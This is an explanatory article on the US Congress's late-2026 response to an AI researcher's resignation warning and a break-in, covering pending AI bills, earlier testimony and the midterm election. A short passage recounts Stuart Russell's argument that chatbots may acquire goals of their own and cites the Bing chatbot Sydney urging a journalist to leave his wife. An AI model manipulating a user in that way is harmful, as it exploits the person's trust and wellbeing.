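| Measure | What it does or would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting and data centre law | Speeds up approval of energy projects and makes large new data centres pay for the electricity demand they add | In force |
| Three chip export bills | Restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill |
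| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and incident reports, and allows emergency orders | Its Democratic co-author was rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires companies to be able to shut down their systems | Lieu planned to push it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Introduced in September |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Would create a duty of care for developers | No agreement |

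The chip bills had been in the works for months. Their prospects improved after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia's lobbying had helped strip Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The policy argument for the controls had changed little since then, but Nvidia was in much deeper trouble.

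### Why members paid attention

Four explanations for the change in mood each fit some of the evidence. Members may have trusted a researcher more than an advocate, responded to the break-in, acted on years of earlier briefings, or been thinking about the election.

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, favoured the researcher, telling the Wall Street Journal that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". But some senators had heard from one in July 2023, when the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He listed human extinction among the risks of AGI in the opening summary of his *Written Testimony*. Russell explained that a chatbot learns by imitating what people write, and because people write to achieve things, it may acquire similar goals of its own. His example was Sydney, the Bing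 chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife.

Blumenthal chaired that subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. Both senators wrote to Altman the day after Coxon's post. Senator Schumer also held nine closed forums on AI in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had opposed the secrecy, say in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and led to a report with little about guardrails.

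Anthropic's Jack Clark had also testified at a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. At that hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that neither the United States nor China should release AI until it was known to be safe. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the lawmakers' understanding as unthinkable months earlier. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Clark said many helpful things, but complained that he kept pulling back from the worst risks.

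Silverman could still be right about most members, since only a few sit on any one committee. But Congress had already heard the claim from Russell, a senior scientist who made a specific request for safety requirements. Unlike Russell, Coxon had just left the company he was warning about, at a personal sacrifice, and had the support of colleagues who still worked there. He also reached a far larger audience. Members were responding to a viral story as well as to a researcher, so their response in September can't show how much the messenger alone mattered.

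Members of Congress who were already talking about AGI in January appear to have been more likely to respond to the warning, though the evidence is rough. Solender and the Wall Street Journal together name 16 members who were seeking some response to AI's dangers. Those 16 include six people on zroe1's January list of members talking about AGI, or 29% of the list, and ten others, or about 2% of the rest of Congress. Reporters tend to call members they already know care about a subject, which inflates the gap. Still, the ten who weren't on the list suggest that concern had spread since January.

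Because of earlier work, legislators also had proposals ready. Obernolte had introduced his bill in June, and Lieu and Foster had met the House Democratic leader about a select committee the week before Coxon resigned. Advocates can reasonably claim to have helped make the subject familiar, but their influence on particular proposals is unproven. The Sanders bill, for example, resembles what ControlAI had asked for in its briefings, though nobody has shown that the briefings led to it.

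The break-in better explains what members chose to do. A committee can demand records of a hack, but it can do little with a researcher's belief about the end of the decade. Subramanyam cited the break-in two weeks before Coxon's post, and Hawley and Blumenthal made it the subject of their letters. It was also an example of the kind of harm Lieu had asked about in 2024, when he demanded to know what a law would stop. But the break-in had been public for weeks before the two senators wrote, so Coxon probably affected the timing. Most likely, the break-in gave members something to investigate and the resignation made delay embarrassing.

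The election mattered more to what passed. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, it can't show how many voters feared extinction. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's safety, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The only law Congress passed dealt with utility bills.

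The campaign also gave Democrats a reason to promise action in 2027 and left the House with only four working days after Coxon's warning. It explains less about the response of Cruz, Hawley and Thune, whose party's president opposed regulation. In November a group of House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but incoming Democratic committee leaders were already lobbying against a select committee that might take over issues their committees handle. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* points out that Trump will still have a veto. Lori Trahan, the Democrat rewriting the FRONTIER Act, may also have to proceed without Obernolte.
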